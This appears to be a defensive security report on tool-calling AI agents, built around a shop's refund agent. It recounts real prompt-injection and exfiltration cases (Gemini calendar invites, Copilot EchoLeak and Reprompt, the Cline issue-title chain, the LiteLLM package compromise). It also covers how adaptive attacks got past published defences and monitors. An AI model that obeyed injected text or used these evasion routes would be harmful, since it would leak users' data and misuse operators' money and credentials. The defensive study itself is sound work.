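# Designing AI agent tool interfaces on the assumption that the model is compromised

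## How a tool-calling agent works and what "compromised" means

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes et al., 2025) describes such agents as models that work on computer systems for human users "by calling tools in a loop". A tool is a function that the software offers to the model, such as looking up an order, sending an email or moving money. A tool call is the model's structured request to run one of these functions, with the tool's name and a value for each argument. The model only produces text. A surrounding program called the runtime reads that text and acts on it, so the model never accesses the order database or the bank directly.

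A tool call has no effect until some ordinary code runs, so designers can put security controls in that code. They need these controls because agents read emails, web pages and documents from strangers, who can write text that changes what the model does. One response is to train the model to resist such text. This report covers another, which is to assume that the training has failed and an attacker now picks the model's tool calls, and then to ask what the software would still let those calls do.

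### The refund agent and its loop

Suppose an online shop runs a support agent that answers customers' tickets and can give money back. It has six tools.

| Tool | Arguments | Effect | Outside text that can come back |
|---|---|---|---|
| read_ticket | ticket number | returns the whole thread of a ticket | everything the customer wrote |
| get_order | order number | returns items, price, delivery details, payment status | names and delivery notes that a customer typed |
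| issue_refund | order number, amount, destination | pays money out | little |
| update_payout_account | account | changes the bank account that receives the shop's takings | little |
| send_email | address, subject, body | sends a message from the shop's mailbox | little |
| fetch_url | web address | downloads a page | the whole page |

The tool update_payout_account looks out of place on a support desk, but including it gives the agent one tool whose misuse would be very expensive. It comes from a test case in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026), an audit of agent frameworks that paired it with issue_refund.

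A customer writes that the kettle in order 4417 arrived broken and asks for the money back. The agent then works as follows.

1. The runtime builds the context, which is all the text the model will read. It contains the shop's standing instructions, the six tool descriptions and the customer's opening message. Each tool description has a name, an explanation in plain English and a schema, a formal list of the arguments and their types.
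2. The model reads the context and emits a call: get_order, with order number 4417.
3. The runtime parses this output, finds get_order in its table of tools, checks that the argument has the right shape and runs the function with the shop's own database login.
4. The runtime adds the result to the context and gives the longer context back to the model, which emits its next call.

On the next pass, the model calls issue_refund to return $39 to the original card. On the pass after that, it calls send_email to tell the customer. It then replies without calling a tool, which ends the loop.

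Real frameworks do much the same. Mellafe Zuvic read the public source code of LangChain and LlamaIndex, two toolkits for building agents. In LangChain, a parser turns the model's output into a tool name and an input, and a dispatcher looks the name up in a table. The tool then runs, in common cases after a check of the input's shape. LlamaIndex looks up the name in the same way and passes the model's arguments to the function. If the name is missing from the table, the model gets a "not found" result and continues. This does not trigger a security event, although people monitoring the logs might want to know that an agent is asking for tools it does not have.

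In a small shop, all six tools could be functions inside the runtime. Other agents get their tools from separate programs through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for finding and calling tools. MCP defines three roles. The host is the application that coordinates the model and keeps the conversation, which in this example is the runtime. A server offers tools, such as a payment provider's. A client is a component of the host that connects to exactly one server. In the November 2025 version of MCP, the client sends a tools/list request to learn what the server offers, and the server can declare that it will send a notice whenever the list changes. The host puts the returned tool descriptions into the model's context, so a server's author can add text there before a customer sends any message.

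The protocol's architecture keeps the full conversation with the host and gives each server only the information it needs. Requests are also stateless, meaning that each stands alone and carries its own protocol version and capabilities. This design is good for privacy between servers, but a payment server may receive a request to refund $39 without the ticket that led to it. The host then has to decide whether the refund makes sense, and the architecture makes the host responsible for security policy and user consent. However, the Model Context Protocol (2026) specification calls tools "model-controlled" and says only that a human SHOULD always be able to deny a call. In technical standards, SHOULD marks a recommendation, so a refund agent that pays out with nobody watching could still conform.

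### Where outsiders reach the loop

Customers write the tickets and some of what get_order returns, such as delivery notes, where a buyer can type anything. Anyone could have written the pages that fetch_url downloads. Tool descriptions come from whoever wrote the tool. All of this text reaches the model through the context.

An attack can also come through outside code. The runtime imports a framework and that framework's dependencies, and a tool server may be someone else's program running on the shop's machine. Mellafe Zuvic notes that loading a poisoned model file in an unsafe format can also run the attacker's program, before the model has read any tickets.

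Outside text can influence a language model because the model reads everything as one sequence of tokens, which are short fragments of text. The runtime marks which parts came from the operator, the user or a tool, but the marks are tokens too, and the model has only learnt from examples how much weight to give them. Conventional computers had a related problem because programs and data share one memory. Processor designers addressed it with the no-execute bit, which flags a region of memory from which the processor will then never run instructions. Christodorescu and colleagues use this comparison to show what agents lack. Developers can train a model to treat certain token sequences as "non-executable", but the model then does so only with some probability, which depends on the input. An attacker writes part of that input and can keep trying to find the 1% of cases that a 99% accurate filter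 gets wrong.

A designer would not want a model that ignored everything except the operator's instructions. The order number 4417 appears only in the ticket, and the model has to act on it. Tool documentation also has to change the model's behaviour, or the model could not learn to use the tool. Christodorescu and colleagues liken this to a program that loads more code while it runs, which is useful but has been hard to secure for decades. They consider telling harmful instructions in the context from useful ones an open research problem. A designer who needs a guarantee now has to base it on something other than how the model interprets its context.

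### A well-formed call may still be unauthorised

The shape check in step 3 tests whether a call is well formed, not whether it is authorised. If the model emits update_payout_account with the account acct_ATTACKER_999, the call passes because the tool exists and the argument is a string, as the schema requires. Authorising the call would require knowing who is asking and what that person may do. The tutorial *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines authorising as granting a principal access to certain information, where a principal is the entity that holds the permissions and answers for their use. An argument's type doesn't identify a principal. For the kettle, the shop's records show whether order 4417 belongs to this customer, what the customer paid and whether the shop has already refunded it.

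Mellafe Zuvic fixed the model's output to this hostile call and passed it through LangChain's normal dispatch to a mock merchant system, and the payout account changed. He uses the test to show what the framework does with such a call, not how often a real model would emit one. His source audit, which also covered the Stripe Agent Toolkit for payments, found that all three products have capability gating, which means the developer decides in advance which tools the agent can see and call. He found that none of them has per-call authorisation by default, which would mean a decision on each proposed call and its actual argument values. This is a preprint by one independent researcher, and it covers only defaults. Developers can add their own checks, and LangChain has optional middleware that refers calls to a human. The finding matters for teams that assumed the default dispatch was a safeguard.

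A richer schema narrows the gap a little. It can include a maximum amount or a fixed list of accounts, and the July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol allows every keyword of the current JSON Schema in a tool's input schema. But a schema shared by all customers cannot specify which orders belong to the customer in a particular ticket. If the runtime writes a new schema for each ticket, the runtime's code makes the authorisation decision and the schema only records it.

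### Three attack channels, two kinds of compromise

In a prompt injection, instructions hidden in material the model reads, such as a web page or a ticket, change what the model does. A jailbreak is input from the user that makes the model ignore limits set by its developer or operator; a customer might use one to get a refund above the shop's limit. A supply-chain payload is hostile code or text that arrives inside a component the agent depends on, such as a package, a tool server or a skill (a bundle of instructions and files that an agent loads for a particular kind of work). The first two categories overlap on a support desk, where the customer is both the user and the author of the ticket, so a hostile ticket could count as either.

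When designers treat a model as compromised, they assume that an attacker has chosen its proposed tool calls, whatever the cause. Mellafe Zuvic argues for ignoring the cause on practical grounds. A trigger phrase that activates a backdoor in the model's weights and a line injected into a ticket can both produce the same call to update_payout_account, and the same rule outside the model denies both. This defence does not depend on finding the backdoor, which remains an unsolved research problem.

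The argument also applies to jailbreaks, but there the attacker is the customer the agent serves. A rule that allows whatever the customer asks for would allow the attack, so the rule has to be based on what the customer is entitled to.

A compromised model can call any of the shop's six tools with any arguments, in any order, and repeat the calls until something stops it. It can combine tools, for example by reading an order with get_order and sending the buyer's address to a stranger with send_email. It can also give the customer false information in its text replies, which no control on tool calls will catch. But it can act on the shop's systems only by proposing calls to the runtime. The model cannot reveal the payment key if the runtime keeps it out of the context, and a call to fetch_url has no effect if that tool is not in the dispatcher's table.

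In a compromised runtime, the attacker's own code is running in the runtime or in a tool process, perhaps because a package update contained it. That code can read the payment key from memory and contact the payment provider directly, without any tool call from the model, so defences that work by inspecting proposed calls can't stop it. Code inside the runtime can also switch off the checks on calls, or log a refund that never happened. If the code runs in a separate tool process, the damage depends on what that process can reach. A hostile fetch_url server with no payment key is far less dangerous than one that shares its memory with issue_refund.

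A supply-chain payload can compromise the model through a hostile sentence in a tool's description, or the process that runs the tool through a hostile function in its code. A compromised model can also lead to a compromised runtime. If the shop had given its agent a tool that runs arbitrary commands inside the runtime's process, a compromised model could propose a command that takes over the runtime. None of the six tools is designed to run arbitrary commands there, but a flaw in one of them might allow it.

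### The older ideas behind the design

Security engineers faced most of this long before language models. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported to the US Air Force on how people with different clearances could share one computer. Existing systems had controls designed for accidents, but Anderson's panel assumed a malicious user with legitimate access who could run his own programs. To contain such a user, the panel proposed a reference monitor, which checks every reference a program makes to data, a device or another program against a list of what that user may do. The monitor must be tamper-proof, always run, and be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

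In the refund agent, the model takes the place of the malicious user's program, and the reference monitor belongs after the model emits a call (step 2 of the loop) and before the tool runs (step 3). Anderson's requirements rule out several designs. If the refund limit is in a notes file that the agent can edit, the model can tamper with the check. If issue_refund has a check and update_payout_account has none, the check does not always run. A second language model that judges the first one's calls does not qualify either, because nobody can test its behaviour completely. Ordinary software can also be too large to analyse. Anderson rejected the supervisor program of a Honeywell operating system as a reference monitor partly because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions. The same objection applies to an agent framework with all its dependencies, which is a reason to put the check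 in a small, separate module.

Two of the eight design principles in Saltzer and Schroeder bear most directly on what that module should do. One is least privilege, which means that every program and user works with only the privileges the job requires. For the shop, this applies to both the list of tools and the credential behind each tool. The issue_refund tool needs a payment key that can make refunds. If that key can also change the payout account, a flaw in the refund code can do more harm. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Suresh Babu, 2026) treats each visible tool as temporary authority in this sense. Its example is an agent that only has to summarise a stranger's email, and so doesn't need a tool for sending email while it reads the message.

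Complete mediation requires the system to check that every access to every object is authorised. Saltzer and Schroeder add that designers should be sceptical of proposals to save time by reusing the result of an earlier check. If a refund agent properly refunds the kettle, the next refund in the conversation may still be improper. A companion principle, fail-safe defaults, bases access on explicit permission, so a call that no rule covers does not run. This is the safer default because a mistake in a list of permissions tends to block something legitimate, and somebody complains, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets something through and may go unnoticed.

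These principles are harder to apply to some agents than to others. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that a general-purpose agent has no fixed job, so the minimum privileges it needs are unknown until the user types a request. They add that a monitor has little to judge when an agent operates a browser through clicks and keystrokes. The refund agent is an easy case because its job hardly varies and a monitor can tell from the name issue_refund what the call does.

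The term "confused deputy" comes from a billing accident described in *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988). Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, had a compiler with permission to write in its own system directory, where it kept usage statistics. The compiler also let users name a file for debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory and which the user had no permission to write to. The operating system let the compiler open the file because the compiler did have permission, and the billing records were lost. Hardy traces the fault to the compiler acting on authority from two sources with no way to state which one it was using for a given request.

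The refund agent combines authority in the same way the compiler did. A customer may ask only about their own orders, but the runtime holds the shop's keys, which work for every order. If the model proposes a refund on somebody else's order, the runtime can misuse the shop's key by paying it. Iyer and Suresh Babu call language-model agents confused deputies by construction, while Mellafe Zuvic applies the term to the runtime. Placing the fault in the runtime is more useful to a designer, because the runtime has the keys and a developer can write a rule there that always applies.

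Hardy's own remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies an object and grants access to it. The user would have handed the compiler a capability for an output file, and since the user had none for the billing file, there would have been nothing to hand over. A shop could borrow the idea by giving the model a reference to this customer's order in place of a free choice of order numbers. (The word needs care. In "capability gating" a capability is a tool that the agent can call, and in MCP it is a feature that a client or server declares.)

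The last of the older ideas is what engineers call "assume breach". *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), published by the US standards institute NIST, assumes that an attacker is already in the organisation's network, so a request gains no trust from coming from inside. It splits access control between a policy decision point, which rules on each request, and a policy enforcement point, which allows or blocks it. Everything behind the last enforcement point is an "implicit trust zone", like the departure lounge beyond airport security, and should be as small as possible. In the refund agent, the model is the insider assumed to be compromised. The decision point is the small module that rules on each call, and the enforcement point is the dispatcher that acts on the ruling. Placing both directly in front of each tool makes the trust zone as small as possible.

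Zero trust only partly applies here. Much of it consists of establishing who is making a request, which is little help because a compromised model's calls come from the shop's genuine agent with its genuine credentials. Rose and colleagues also grant access per session, and accept that authorisation may have happened only "sometime recently". That is too lax for an agent, because the model can read a hostile ticket halfway through a session, and from then on the attacker chooses the calls while the login, process and credentials stay the same. Complete mediation, an older and stricter rule that requires a check on every call, suits the refund agent better.

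## Attacks through text: prompt injection and jailbreaks

The hostile text that compromises the refund agent partway through a session can come from the user or from an outsider. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) calls the attack a jailbreak when the user goes against what the model's designer intended, and a prompt injection when an outsider goes against what the user intended. In a prompt injection, the outsider controls only some of the content that the agent reads, and the victim is the user, who asked for something harmless.

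Whether an attack is a prompt injection or a jailbreak determines what software can check a proposed tool call against. If a web page makes an agent email the user's files to a stranger, the call doesn't match the user's request, so software with access to the request might detect the attack. In a jailbreak, the call does match the request, so software can only check it against what the user is allowed to do.

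### How an injection works

Researchers at Miggo Security attacked Google's Gemini assistant by sending a target a calendar invitation with instructions in its description, as The Hacker News reported in *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (2026). Nothing happened until the target asked Gemini an ordinary question about upcoming meetings. Gemini then read the description with the rest of the calendar, summarised the target's private meetings, wrote the summary into a new event and gave the target a harmless answer. Many companies' calendar settings would let the attacker open the new event. Google has since fixed the flaw.

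A calendar assistant is supposed to create events, so blocking unusual tools would not have helped. It would not help with send_email in the refund agent either, because the agent needs that tool for nearly every ticket.

The simplest injections order the model to disregard its instructions, while better ones look like part of its task. Nasr and colleagues succeeded with one that presented the attacker's actions as steps the agent had to finish before it could do the user's task. Others imitated messages from the system's operator. Mellafe Zuvic reports tests in which the same dangerous action was requested either bluntly or as a requirement of the user's task. The model mistral-large attempted the action in 2.7% of trials with the blunt wording and 45.9% with the task-aligned wording. For gemma-3-12b-it the rates were 0% and 57.1%, so a test suite of blunt attacks would have made that model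 look immune. In Spanish, however, the Latin American model Latam-GPT attempted fewer unauthorised actions with the task-aligned wording, possibly because it had trouble with the format of tool calls.

Developers often respond by putting markers around outside text and telling the model to treat it as data. The markers are only more tokens, and as Alpay and Alpay (2026) note in *AgentSecBench*, nothing in the model's arithmetic forces the weight of the untrusted text to zero. The paper calls such marking "annotation" and contrasts it with "enforcement", in which software removes forbidden text before the model runs or rejects a forbidden action afterwards. Annotation may still prevent many attacks, but the designer then depends on an estimate of how the model will behave under attack.

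Injected text can also take effect long after it is planted. Chu's (2026) review of 116 papers, *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, describes attacks that plant text in an agent's long-term memory, where it can influence an unrelated session weeks later. One attack used only ordinary queries and achieved a 98.2% injection success rate, which measures whether the text was planted, not whether a harmful call followed. The refund agent has no long-term memory of this kind, but its tickets can have the same effect. Because read_ticket returns the whole thread, a hostile line that a customer wrote in March re-enters the context every time the agent opens that ticket.

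The outsider may be a criminal. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are now developing tools for these attacks. The outsider may also be an ordinary company. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), Alibaba Cloud sent agents prompts requesting local data and operating instructions as part of its anti-abuse measures, and has said it will stop. Text that fetch_url downloads is therefore untrusted even when it comes from a well-known company.

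### How a jailbreak works, and when it matters to tools

A model's refusals are learnt behaviour, and a jailbreaker looks for wording that the training did not cover. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, one request that succeeded was for dangerous information as background for a spy thriller. Programs can also search for such wording. One well-known method, GCG, adjusts a 20-token suffix over 500 steps, querying the model 512 times per step, or 256,000 times in all. Human experts routinely do better by trial and error.

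Most jailbreak research measures whether the model produces harmful text, but a tool designer worries about harmful actions. Offensive text from a shop's agent would embarrass the shop, but the shop loses money if a customer persuades the agent to refund $900 for a $39 kettle. This is possible only because the agent can issue refunds and the customer can't. If the agent ran its tools with the customer's own rights, a jailbreak wouldn't let the customer do anything new with them.

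Software cannot always tell where text came from. The Hacker News' *Researchers Reveal Reprompt Attack Allowing Single-Click Data Exfiltration From Microsoft Copilot* (2026) describes an attack that began with a link to Microsoft's own site. The link contained a prompt, so one click submitted the attacker's text as if it were the victim's request. Copilot's safeguard against leaks applied only to the first request, so the attacker got around it by having Copilot do everything twice. Microsoft has fixed the flaw, which did not affect enterprise customers of Microsoft 365 Copilot. A runtime that trusted everything marked as user input would have trusted the attacker's prompt. It is safer to consider who could have written each piece of text and what that person is allowed to do.

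### From an issue title to a stolen publishing key

The Cline case of 2026 shows how far an injection can travel when the agent has a powerful tool. Cline is an open-source coding assistant. Its developers keep the code on GitHub, a site where anyone with an account can open an "issue" to report a problem. In December 2025 they added an agent, built on Anthropic's Claude, to read each new issue and respond. Its tools could run shell commands, edit files and fetch web pages. Rizwan (2026), in *Post-mortem*, gives the developers' account of what went wrong. Adnan Khan, in *Clinejection* (2026), gives that of the researcher who found the flaw, and Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, reconstructs the attack from public archives. Together they describe this chain:

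1. The runtime copied each issue's title directly into the model's prompt. On 28 January 2026 an attacker opened an issue whose title looked like a performance complaint, followed by a supposed preliminary step, which was to install a helper package.
2. A model that accepts such a title proposes a shell command to install the package, and the runtime executes it. Khan got this result in every attempt on a copy of the repository.
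3. Installing the package runs a script inside it. The model has no chance to inspect the script, and the attacker's own code is now running on the build machine. In the terms used here, a compromised model has led to a compromised runtime.
4. The agent's job had few permissions of its own, but it shared a cache of stored files with the nightly release job. By planting files in that cache, the attacker's code could get itself run by the release job, which had the keys for publishing new versions.
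5. On 17 February someone used an exposed key to publish a version of Cline's command-line tool. It also installed OpenClaw, another agent, on the machine of anyone who downloaded it in the next eight hours.

The link between the January issue and the stolen key is an inference. Khan calls the issue-reading agent the most obvious route but not a certain one. Bargury is highly confident of the link, although the attacker's scripts had disappeared by the time he looked. He thinks the attacker copied the technique from a public repository where Khan had been testing it.

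Ordinary mistakes by the developers made the incident worse. Khan reported the flaw on 1 January, but they acted only when he published it on 9 February. They removed the agent within half an hour but deleted the wrong key, so the exposed one still worked. The damage was small because OpenClaw is a legitimate program and the intruder changed nothing else important in the package.

The agent's job was to read a bug report and respond to it, which doesn't require a shell. Rizwan concludes that giving it one was "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". The person who opened the issue was also the agent's user, much as a customer is on a support desk, so there was no innocent user's request to compare the command with. The useful comparison was with what a stranger on GitHub is allowed to do to Cline's build machines.

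An attack can also leak data without a harmful tool call. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, trace an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that began with an email to an employee. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal files. Its answer included an image whose web address contained confidential data. The employee's program fetched the image automatically, and the data went out with the request. The attack got past an injection classifier, a link filter and a list of approved domains. It got past the list by going through a Microsoft Teams service that was on it. Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025 and saw no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

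Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known injection weaponised for data theft in a production system. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier email attack on Copilot, but it required the victim to click a link, and Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024. If the shop's chat window loads images automatically, its designer should count the window as another way to send data out, alongside send_email and fetch_url.

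### How well models and filters resist

Many published defences looked strong because their developers had tested them against fixed lists of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues, 14 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, tested 12 of these defences against adaptive attackers, who adjust their approach to each defence. In their automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposes candidate texts, scores how close each comes to the goal, and uses the best to produce the next batch. One version uses the model's gradients, which indicate how small changes in the input would affect the output. Another trains a language model to write better attacks, and a third randomly alters attacks and keeps the most successful. The researchers also ran an online competition with more than 500 human participants, and for each defence they chose the attack they thought most likely to work.

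| Approach | Defence | What the attacker had to achieve | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the prompt | Spotlighting; Prompt Sandwiching | an injected task in a simulated workspace | above 95% for each |
| Wording of the prompt | RPO | harmful text | 96% and 98%, by two methods |
| Training on attacks | Circuit Breakers | harmful text | 100% |
| Training on attacks | StruQ | a set phrase in the output | every case tested |
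| Training on attacks | MetaSecAlign | an injected task in a simulated workspace | 96% |
| Separate filter | Protect AI; PromptGuard; Model Armor | an injection that passes the filter and works | above 90% for each |
| Separate filter | PIGuard | an injection that passes the filter and works | 71% |
| Hidden test | Data Sentinel | a different task from the one assigned | every case tested |
| Hidden test | MELON | a malicious tool call | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the defence |

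The fixed attacks had succeeded far less often. Spotlighting, which marks untrusted text so that the model can tell where it came from, and Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, had let through as few as 1% of them. MetaSecAlign had let through 2%.

The MELON defence runs the model a second time with a dummy request to summarise the tool results, and flags an injection if the same tool calls reappear. An adaptive automated attack evaded this check by finding text that was harmful only when the model was not summarising. People did at least as well as automated attacks. On a subset of the tests, automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human contestants collectively succeeded in all of them.

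Each attempt in the automated tests is a whole search on one test case and may involve many candidate texts, so a 95% success rate doesn't mean that a single hostile ticket has a 95% chance of working. The attackers had ample computing power and, against the filters, could see the filter's confidence score. A customer writing to a shop can't see that score but can see whether the refund arrives. The benchmarks differ from row to row, so readers can't use the table to rank the defences. Only some rows involve tools. The two jailbreak defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, were tested against requests for harmful text, so their figures don't measure how often a customer could talk the shop's agent into a refund.

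More recent models, or at least the expensive ones, resist fixed attacks better. Mellafe Zuvic summarises a sweep of 27 models in which every injection used the more persuasive, task-aligned wording. The mean attempt rate was 0.603 for 12 cost-optimised models and 0.189 for 15 flagships. A trial counted as an attempt if the model proposed an unauthorised call or revealed a planted marker. The test harness blocked any real effect, so these rates do not measure breaches.

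Individual models varied widely around these averages. GPT-4o-mini and GLM-4.5-air attempted the unauthorised action every time, GLM-5.2 in 8.7% of trials and Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) never, while some other flagships did badly. The gap between cheaper models and flagships has no confidence interval, but it still matters to a shop that handles thousands of tickets, because companies buy cheaper models for that kind of work.

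A rate of zero is also weaker evidence than it looks. If a model resists all 50 attacks in a test, its true failure rate could still be nearly 6% at the usual 95% confidence level, and that bound applies only to attacks like the ones tested.

Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, tested two small open models, with 156 attack episodes for each model and defence. With a strict monitor outside the model and no warnings in the prompt, Qwen2.5-1.5B proposed the attacker's call in 64% of episodes and the larger Qwen2.5-7B in 84%, presumably because the larger model was better at following instructions, including the attacker's. A warning in the prompt barely changed the smaller model's rate, from 67% to 65%, but cut the larger model's from 86% to 55%. Spotlighting plus a detector lowered the rates to 12% and 0%, respectively. Nasr and colleagues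 would not accept these last two figures as proof of robustness, because the attacks did not adapt to the defences. The results still suggest that a team should measure a defence on the model it uses.

### What repeated attempts do to a low rate

Suppose each hostile ticket has a 1% chance of making the agent propose the attacker's call. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* tickets succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the chance for each. For 100 tickets, that is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The chance reaches 50% after 69 tickets and 95% after 299. Cutting *p* tenfold, to 0.1%, lowers the result for 100 tickets to about 10%, but an attacker can open more tickets with almost no effort, and 1,000 of them bring the chance back to 63%.

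Repeated attacks are often not independent. A 1% success rate could mean that one hostile text in a hundred always works and the other 99 never do. In that case, an attacker who picks one text at random and sends it 100 times has a 1% chance of success, while an attacker who sends 100 different texts picked at random has a 63% chance that at least one works. Assuming independence therefore overstates the risk from an attacker who repeats the same text.

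Treating attempts as independent understates the danger from an attacker who learns. The loop that Nasr and colleagues used makes later attempts better than earlier ones. Aljumaily and colleagues simulated such an attacker against a combination of warnings and a detector that let through 6.6% of single attempts. At that rate, the chance that at least one of 25 independent attempts succeeds is about 82%, but their simulated adaptive attacker reached 100%. That 100% is not a measurement. It follows from the simulation's assumption that such defences weaken as the attempts go on, which the real test on the larger Qwen model contradicted.

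The attacker may not need to practise on the shop, because anyone can rent the same model, build a rough copy of the refund agent and try texts on it until one works. The shop then receives only one ticket, so a limit on tickets per customer does nothing. Cline's attacker seems to have had a similar head start, if Bargury is right that the technique came from Khan's test repository. But the shop can suspend an account after several suspicious tickets, and it can change its prompt or model so that a text that worked last week fails. The formula includes none of these factors and is best read as a reason not to be reassured by 1%.

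### Whether better models make the assumption unnecessary

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks designers should plan for failure. It compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately. David C writes in the NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that current language models "simply do not enforce a security boundary" inside a prompt, so the same fix isn't available. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* reports his conclusion that the weakness may never go away entirely and that defenders should concentrate on reducing its impact. According to TechRadar's *Prompt injection attacks might 'never be properly mitigated' UK NCSC warns*, the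 agency urges developers to treat models as "confusable deputies", a variation on Hardy's term.

OpenAI also considers prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", but it is more hopeful about the risk. It says rapid discovery and repair can "materially reduce real-world risk over time" (both quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI says it's had to protect its Atlas AI browser*). *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker that OpenAI trained to find flaws in its browser agent. In one demonstration, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. The agent was supposed to draft an out-of-office reply but instead sent the user's resignation to the chief executive (recounted in eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas*). OpenAI then trained the agent against attacks of that kind.

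One could argue that a good enough model makes it a waste of effort to assume the model is compromised. People still use email although nobody has eliminated scams. Restrictions also limit what agents can do. Aljumaily and colleagues cite CaMeL, a design that controls what untrusted data can influence, which completed 77% of the tasks in a standard benchmark, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. Cline's developers gave up their issue-reading agent altogether. If flagship models already refuse four injections out of five and the next generation refuses 99 out of 100, a shop might prefer the occasional loss to an agent that keeps turning honest customers away.

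This argument is reasonable for mistakes that do little harm and can be reversed. But it relies on attack success rates measured mostly with fixed attacks, and the results of adaptive tests are less reassuring. Those tests date from 2025, so they don't show that the newest flagship models would do as badly. Still, nobody has yet shown a success rate near zero when the attacker can keep searching for an attack that works.

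Experience with repairs supports the same conclusion. After researchers got ChatGPT to leak email by adding the stolen data to web addresses, OpenAI stopped it from altering addresses. One of the same researchers then supplied a set of fixed addresses, one per character, and had ChatGPT spell out the data by opening them in order, as Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* describes. OpenAI fixed that too, in December 2025. The following July, according to Constantin (2026) in *AI agent security*, four research teams broke AI agents, including Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, in four different ways within ten days.

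Defences inside the model's context also interfere with harmless tasks, as restrictions do. In the simulation by Aljumaily and colleagues, warnings plus a detector cut the completion of harmless tasks from 100% to 96%, while a strict monitor outside the model cut it to 98%. These figures cover only one set of tasks, and a strict monitor would probably reduce completion more for an open-ended agent than for the refund agent.

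A better model and an external check can also work together. Alpay and Alpay prove that the chance that a forbidden action runs is at most the chance that the model proposes it, multiplied by the chance that the check misses it. If the check misses one bad call in 100, about 0.19% of attacks would get through with the flagships' average attempt rate of 18.9%, and about 0.6% with the cheaper models' 60.3%. Choosing the flagships reduces successful attacks roughly threefold, and adding the check reduces them a hundredfold. But an attacker who controls the arguments will look for the one call in 100 that the check misses, so a rule with no such gap is better than a filter with a low average miss rate.

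For the refund agent, then, the figures support paying for a model that resists attacks well and still designing the tools as if it will fail. How much to spend on that design depends on the tool. The shop can absorb a wrong refund of $39, and a slightly better model may be the cheapest way to have fewer of them. A changed payout account could cost the shop all its takings until somebody notices. No customer's ticket ever requires that change, so the shop can always refuse it without losing any useful work.

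## Attacks through the supply chain: packages, tool servers and instruction files

A rule that refuses every change to the payout account protects the shop only while the code that applies it is sound. Unlike a hostile ticket, a supply-chain payload can sometimes alter that code directly, because it arrives inside something the shop chose to install. The table sorts these payloads by what an attacker gains from each.

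| Component | Gain from hostile code in it | Gain from hostile text in it |
|---|---|---|
| Package, such as an agent framework | control of any process that loads it, often the runtime | little, unless an agent reads its documentation |
| Tool server on the shop's own machine | control of the server's process and access to whatever it can reach | influence over the model through tool descriptions and results |
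| Tool server on a supplier's machine | every argument the shop sends it, and control over the answers | the same influence over the model |
| Skill | control of the process that runs its scripts | influence over the model through its instructions |
| Instruction file in a project folder | none, as it contains no code | influence over any agent that reads it |

Unlike hostile text, hostile code works without the model having to follow it, so even a model that resisted every injection would not stop it. Two attacks on one popular package in 2026 show what hostile code can do to an agent's runtime.

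### LiteLLM in March 2026

JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* describes LiteLLM as an open-source Python library that lets developers call over 100 language-model services in one format. It can also run as a proxy, a server that keeps a company's keys for those services and forwards requests to them. A shop could use it to connect the refund agent's runtime to a model.

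The March attack began with Trivy, a scanner that checks software for known vulnerabilities. LiteLLM's developers ran Trivy in their build pipeline, the automated process that tests and publishes each release. According to BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026), a group called TeamPCP used one of Trivy's service accounts to publish a poisoned version of the scanner on 19 March. LiteLLM's script always installed the latest version, so the pipeline installed the poisoned one.

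In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), describe two other mistakes that made this serious. Every step of the pipeline ran in one shared environment, which contained long-lived credentials for publishing releases. A scanner that only needed to read code could therefore read those credentials too, and Dholakia and Jaff believe the poisoned Trivy copied them. Cline's build system had a similar weakness, because its issue-reading agent shared a cache with the job that published releases.

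On 24 March the attackers uploaded versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 directly to PyPI, the public Python package index. They never changed the source code on GitHub, so a developer who reviewed the repository before upgrading would have found nothing wrong.

HiddenLayer's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) explains that the hostile code in version 1.82.7 ran when a program imported LiteLLM's proxy module. Version 1.82.8 also included a file named litellm_init.pth. Python processes .pth files whenever it starts, so the code ran on any use of Python in that installation, even by a program that never imported LiteLLM.

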